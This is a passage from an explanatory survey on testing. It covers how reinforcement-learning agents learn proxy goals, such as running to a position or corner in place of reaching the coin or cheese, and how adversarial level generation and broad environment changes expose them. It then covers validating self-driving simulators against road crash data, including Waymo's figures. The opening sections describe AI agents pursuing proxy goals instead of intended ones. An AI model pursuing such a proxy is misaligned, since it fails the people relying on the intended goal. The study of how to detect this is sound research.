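In the cheese-in-the-corner world, random sampling produced agents that went for the cheese only when separating levels made up about 10% of training levels. Every version of the method did so when they made up 1%. The most advanced version, which used an exact solver to calculate the maximum reward, worked in all three worlds with shares as low as 1 in 100,000. If the training distribution contained no separating levels, the method worked only when the random changes in step 4 could create them. The adversary needs no information about the proxy,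 but the possible levels must include some that separate the proxy from the intended goal.

An exact solver is rarely available. The alternative tested estimates regret as the best reward any run has achieved on the level so far minus the agent's current average. With this estimate, the advanced method did worse than random sampling in the keys-and-chests world. Levels with few chests rarely produce a high reward by chance, so the agent's regret on them looked small.

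The evaluation depended on knowing the proxy, although the training didn't. The researchers built each world around a proxy they suspected, then tested the agents on batches of 256 levels that mostly distinguished pursuing it from pursuing the intended goal. They also ran 122 levels with the same walls and mouse starting point, changing only where the cheese was, to map the cheese positions each agent could handle. These tests show that the method can remove known proxies without using knowledge of them in training, but whether the trained agents had other proxies is unknown.

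Testers could also use regret directly as a failure predicate. Like a predicate based on reward, it needs a reward that is correct even in strange situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume this but say the assumption may not hold in practice. A search for high regret would also find agents that are merely clumsy, so testers still have to look at the runs.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested every combination of two features, colour and shape, instead of searching for the worst case. They trained agents to find an object of one colour and shape in a maze, some in one stage and some in two stages with different objects. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. Four colours and six shapes gave 24 objects and 276 pairs, and each agent ran 100 episodes per pair, or 27,600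 in total. Green and two of the shapes had never been goals in training.

The preferences were mostly consistent. When Brown and Young gave each object a single score based on three quarters of the pairs, the scores correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the remaining pairs. So a tester could run some of the pairs and predict most of the rest.

Some of the preferences would have been hard to guess. Training an agent on one feature sometimes made it value or avoid another. Agents trained in two stages kept some preference for features of the first object, even when the second object didn't share them. A tester who considered only the last stage of training would have had no reason to test for those features. However, Brown and Young tested only colour and shape, in a small maze, with one training run for each agent. Their agents generally followed shape more than colour,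 while the agent in the yellow-line maze followed colour, so a guess based on one experiment may be wrong in the next.

*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) finds the proxy by reading the agent's policy, a decision tree that a person can follow step by step. During training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved, and the tree showed that the agent hadn't learned to look for the goal. When the test moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, which confirms that it depended on the old layout. But it could just as well have gotten stuck from a loss of skill as from pursuing a wrong goal. Reading the policy is also much harder for a large neural network.

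### Changing many things at once

A tester doesn't always need to guess the exact proxy. Moving the coin separates "get the coin" from every proxy that depends on position. Di Langosco and colleagues saw the agent run past the coin before they knew whether its goal was to move right or to reach the wall. The predicate only has to include the intended goal, so a few broad changes to the environment can expose proxies that nobody suspected.

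Training experiments give this idea some support. When Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level, the trained agent could collect coins placed anywhere, so a modest change in training removed the proxy across a much wider range. In the cheese maze, however, the cheese's position had to vary over a large region during training before the agent stopped using location. Brown and Young's results are better evidence for broad testing, because testing every pair of objects revealed preferences the researchers had not set out to find.

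Broad tests can also need few runs. Suppose training held 20 parameters fixed, and a tester gives each one a new value in a random half of the runs. If changing one particular parameter is enough to separate a proxy from the intended goal, the proxy shows up in about half the runs. If three particular parameters have to change together, it shows up in about an eighth, and 23 runs have a 95% chance of including at least one such case.

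Changing 20 parameters at once may break the agent's skills, and an agent that gets stuck or dies early gives little evidence about its goal. The tester can start from a failing run and restore the parameters one at a time until the agent moves competently again. If it then heads for the wrong place, the parameters still changed include the one that separates the intended goal from the proxy.

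## Checking simulated failure rates against road data

A simulated failure rate is a prediction about real use, so testers can check it by counting the same event on the road. The check is stronger when they count more events. If a car brakes hard once every 100 miles, 10,000 miles of driving produce about 100 events. That is enough to measure the rate within about 10%, and to detect a simulator that produces half as many events over the same distance. If a serious crash happens once in 100 million miles, testers will have no crashes to compare for years.

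Confirming a simulator's rate for a frequent event doesn't confirm its rate for a rare one. Suppose a simulator predicts one near miss every 1,000 miles and one serious crash in every 100,000 near misses. A few hundred thousand miles of driving can confirm the near-miss rate. The fraction of near misses that become serious crashes depends on how the brakes behave at their limit, what the sensors register at very short range and how other drivers react to an emergency stop. A simulator can get all of these wrong and still produce the right number of near misses.

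### Probability of failure per scenario

Xingyu Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, propose a common unit for simulated and real tests, the probability of failure per scenario (pfs). (Xingyu Zhao is not the Zhao of the lane-change study.) The pfs is the chance that the car fails in a scenario drawn at random from the operating distribution, which is the failure rate $p$ with one scenario as one run.

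They use it to compare two ways of finding faults. Mile-based testing meets scenarios as often as they occur in real driving. Scenario-based testing divides driving into types, such as cut-ins, and runs a set number of tests on each. Suppose the car has one fault, which causes a failure in a share $q$ of real scenarios, and engineers remove it completely if any test reveals it. After $t$ tests, the expected pfs is

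$$q(1-q)^t \quad\text{or}\quad q\prod_i (1-d_i)^{t_i},$$

where the first formula is for mile-based testing and the second for scenario-based testing, with $t_i$ tests of type $i$ that each reveal the fault with probability $d_i$.

For example, let $q$ be 1 in 10,000 and suppose the tester can run 10,000 tests. Scenario-based testing spreads them evenly over 100 types, and the fault occurs in only one type.

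| Share of real driving that belongs to the faulty type | Chance that mile-based testing misses the fault | Chance that scenario-based testing misses it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 0.003% |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 37% |
| 1 in 10 | 37% | 90% |

Scenario-based testing is better when the faulty scenario type is rarer in real driving than in the test plan. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither approach is always better. They also cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults each caused a failure, on average, only once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing such faults barely lowers the failure rate, no matter how many a test finds. The model assumes that a repair never introduces a new fault, which is optimistic for software that changes every few weeks.

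### Risk Estimation Fidelity

Zhao and colleagues also propose a test of the simulator itself, called Risk Estimation Fidelity (REF). Let $\hat\theta^r$ be the pfs estimated from real scenarios and $\hat\theta^s$ the pfs estimated from simulated ones. The simulator passes at tolerance $\epsilon$ and confidence $1-\alpha$ if

$$\Pr\big(|\hat\theta^s - \hat\theta^r| < \epsilon\big) > 1-\alpha.$$

The gap between the simulated and road failure rates comes from sampling error in the road data, sampling error in the simulation, and the simulator's bias. More road data and more simulation runs reduce the sampling errors, but only a better simulator reduces the bias.

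Their example uses invented numbers, with near misses as the failures, a tolerance of 2 percentage points and a confidence of 95%:

1. On the road, 17 of 500 scenarios end in a near miss, or 3.4%.
2. In simulation, 45 of 2,000 do, or 2.25%. The gap is 1.15 points with a standard error of 0.88, which gives a probability of 83% that it lies within the tolerance. The simulator fails.
3. With 4,000 simulated runs and 102 near misses, the probability is 91%, so it fails again.
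4. Engineers improve the simulator, and 58 of 2,000 runs end in a near miss. The probability is now just over 95%, and the simulator passes.
5. The tester runs 50,000 simulated scenarios and gets a rate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval from 2.69% to 2.98%.

The last interval is much narrower than the evidence justifies, because it covers only the simulated rate. The 500 road scenarios put the real rate between about 1.8% and 5.0%, and the 50,000 simulated runs don't narrow that range. The tolerance of 2 percentage points is also more than half of the rate being measured. The procedure also lets engineers adjust the simulator and retest it on the same 500 scenarios, so a pass may partly reflect the peculiarities of that sample.

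The test is nearly uninformative when failures are rare. If the true rate is 1 in 100 million, 500 road scenarios will almost certainly contain no failures, and a simulator that can never produce a failure will match them perfectly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this. They treat a failed test as good evidence that something is wrong with the simulator or the road sample, but say that a pass needs support from other evidence, such as the quality of the physical models. They also note that relative error often matters more than absolute error in real safety cases. Setting the tolerance at half the true rate would require about 15 real failures, even with an unbiased simulator and unlimited simulated runs, which means about 1.5 billion road scenarios if the true rate is 1 in 100 million.

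### What driverless fleets have shown

Waymo has the largest public record. It reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers on the same kinds of roads, excluding freeways. The table gives the crash counts that Waymo's figures imply. The 95% Poisson intervals treat the human rate as exact, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

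| Crash severity | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Miles per 100 such crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79% to 85%) | 150 million |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77% to 85%) | 340 million |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85% to 99%) | 9 billion |

Injury and airbag crashes are common enough for a firm conclusion. The data also show that the rate of serious crashes is far below the human rate, but three crashes are too few to estimate it precisely, since they are consistent with a true average anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8. One more case would raise the rate by a third, and a case could be missing because Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" when it cannot obtain the police report in time. Single cities provide even less evidence. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, but human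 drivers would have a 15% chance of covering the same distance without one.

Deaths are too rare to draw any conclusion from. Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it doesn't report them separately. Its mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure applies to a fleet that has had no deaths.

Independent and peer-reviewed studies covering fewer miles found similar results. Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) analysed 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (*Traffic Injury Prevention*) and found no significant increase in any of 11 crash types. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*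 (2026) found that the rate of crashes a person would normally report to the police was 68% lower than for human drivers. The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, while in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher. The overall reduction is based on 64 crashes and has an interval of roughly 60% to 76%.

IIHS could not calculate a rate for the other companies because they don't publish their mileage and the law doesn't require them to. Tesla has since released a figure. *5 млн км без единой аварии* (2026), a Russian news report, says that Tesla's robotaxis had covered 5 million kilometres by 18 October 2026 without an injury, compared with 9 injuries expected of human drivers. If that benchmark is right, the rule of three gives an upper bound on Tesla's injury rate of about a third of the human rate. But AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes,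 Including One At High Speed* notes that the figure leaves out miles driven with a safety monitor on board.

All of these figures compare self-driving cars with human drivers. To test a simulator, a company would have to compare its simulated crash rate with the road rate for the same software and streets. Comparing the types of crash as well would make the test stricter. Of Waymo's 183 injury crashes, 88 were front-to-rear collisions between vehicles and only 12 were sideswipes. A simulator that predicted 183 injury crashes, most of them sideswipes, would match the total but get the types wrong.

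### Disputes over the human benchmark

Minor crashes are the most numerous but the hardest to compare with human driving. Until a rule change in 2025, self-driving companies had to report even a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. IIHS judged that only 22% of the 736 self-driving crashes it examined were serious enough for an ordinary driver to report. Waymo's page gives the unreported share of human property-damage crashes as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another, and the second figure implies a human crash rate about a third higher than the first. A company validating its simulator avoids this problem because it can count its own minor crashes by the same rule in simulation and on the road.

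The injury comparison depends less on such corrections. Waymo raises the human rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%.

Waymo also weights the human crash rate by where in each city its cars drive, so the rate changes as the service spreads. The human rate for serious crashes fell from 0.23 to 0.21 per million miles between the releases covering March and June 2026. The weighting can't adjust for the time of day, because the data on human mileage are annual averages.

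A more basic objection is about which human drivers to compare with. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports critics who say that the average human-driven fleet includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. This is partly fair, since the benchmark measures current traffic and not a careful driver in a new car. But Waymo cites evidence that emergency braking halves only rear-end crashes, which are about a quarter of the total. It also cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re over 25 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than all human drivers and 90% fewer than those in cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so newer cars explain little of the gap.

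### Combining a few real runs with many simulated ones

Testers can use simulated runs to make a small road sample more precise, without assuming that the simulator is right. They drive $n$ scenarios on the road and rebuild each in the simulator, so that every scenario has a real outcome $Y_i$ and a simulated outcome $S_i$, both equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. They then simulate $N$ further scenarios from the same operating distribution. The estimate is

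$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} S_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - S_i).$$

The first term is the simulated failure rate, and the second is the simulator's average error on the scenarios that have both simulated and real outcomes. This method is called prediction-powered inference. Its estimate equals the real failure rate on average, however inaccurate the simulator is.

Suppose the failures are near misses, and the 10,000 paired scenarios turn out as follows.

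| | Near miss in simulation | No near miss in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss on the road | 200 | 100 |
| No near miss on the road | 50 | 9,650 |

The failure rate is 3.0% in 10,000 road scenarios and 2.5% in simulations of the same scenarios, so the correction is 0.5 points. If a further million simulated scenarios give a rate of 2.4%, adding the correction gives a combined estimate of 2.9%. Its standard error is 0.12 points, compared with 0.17 for the road data alone. Reaching that precision with road data alone would take about 19,000 scenarios. If the simulated and road outcomes had differed in only 10 of the 10,000 scenarios, five in each direction, the combined estimate would have been as precise as road data from about 225,000 scenarios.

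The method of control variates adds a factor $c$ that sets how much to trust the simulator:

$$\hat p_c = \bar Y_n - c\,(\bar S_n - \bar S_N),$$

where $\bar Y_n$ and $\bar S_n$ are the averages over the paired scenarios and $\bar S_N$ is the average over the extra simulated ones. With $c = 1$ this is the previous formula, and with $c = 0$ it ignores the simulator. When $N$ is very large, the best choice reduces the variance by a factor of $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated outcomes. In the example $c$ should be about 0.8, which improves the estimate only slightly. A useless simulator has a correlation of zero, and the best $c$ is then zero too.

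Neither formula helps with the rarest failures. If none of the 10,000 paired scenarios fails on the road or in the simulator, the correction and its calculated standard error are both zero. The combined estimate then equals the simulated rate and looks just as precise. But by the rule of three, failures that the simulator misses could occur in up to 3 of every 10,000 scenarios, which is 30,000 times a simulated rate of 1 in 100 million.

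### How software updates weaken old mileage

The pairs must also come from the software the tester wants to assess. Waymo's 271 million miles cover many software releases, and Waymo pools them because splitting them would leave too little data in each group. Zhao and colleagues warn that the usual statistical models assume a constant failure rate, but a software update can change that rate.

Between the end of March and the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars drove about 51 million miles, or about 16 million every four weeks. If a new release replaced the old one across the fleet, its first four weeks would produce about 11 injury crashes at the current rate. A release that doubled the rate would produce about 22, and the company would usually notice the increase. Serious crashes are too rare to measure well in four weeks. If none occurred, that would show only that the new release's rate was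 below 0.19 per million miles, just under the human rate of 0.21. Even a release with ten times the current rate of serious crashes would have only about two in four weeks, and Waymo's pooled reduction in serious crashes would still be above 90%.

Miles driven with an old release still count as evidence about a new one if engineers can show that the new release is no worse. Zhao and colleagues point to existing statistical models for reasoning from such a claim. Engineers can gather some of the evidence for it in simulation by running both releases on the same recorded scenarios and comparing them case by case. But the comparison covers only situations the simulator can reproduce, and an update can make the car worse in others.

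### Waiting for road data or trusting the simulator

Simulation is useful largely because road data accumulates slowly. At its mid-2026 pace, Waymo's fleet would take about 45 years to have 100 serious crashes, and Waymo would release many new versions of its software in that time. Those crashes would also injure or kill people, which testing is supposed to prevent. Waymo therefore assesses each release before it goes on the road and later checks that process against crash data. It relies partly on simulation to assess the risk of deaths. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Because the original crashes involved human drivers, they don't include any new kinds that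 driverless cars might cause.

Road data are useful because they include whatever the simulator leaves out. For example, Waymo's recalls over flooded roads and freeway closures followed events in traffic. But Streetsblog USA's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026) notes that crash counts don't record cars that block emergency responders or pass school buses. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, says the present reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

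A few crashes can refute an optimistic simulation long before there are enough miles to confirm it. Suppose a simulator had predicted one serious crash per billion miles for Waymo's fleet, including crashes that other drivers cause. The fleet had three in 271 million miles. If the prediction were right, the chance of three or more would be about 1 in 400, so these crashes would be strong evidence against the simulator. They would be compatible with a prediction of one per 100 million miles or one per 50 million.
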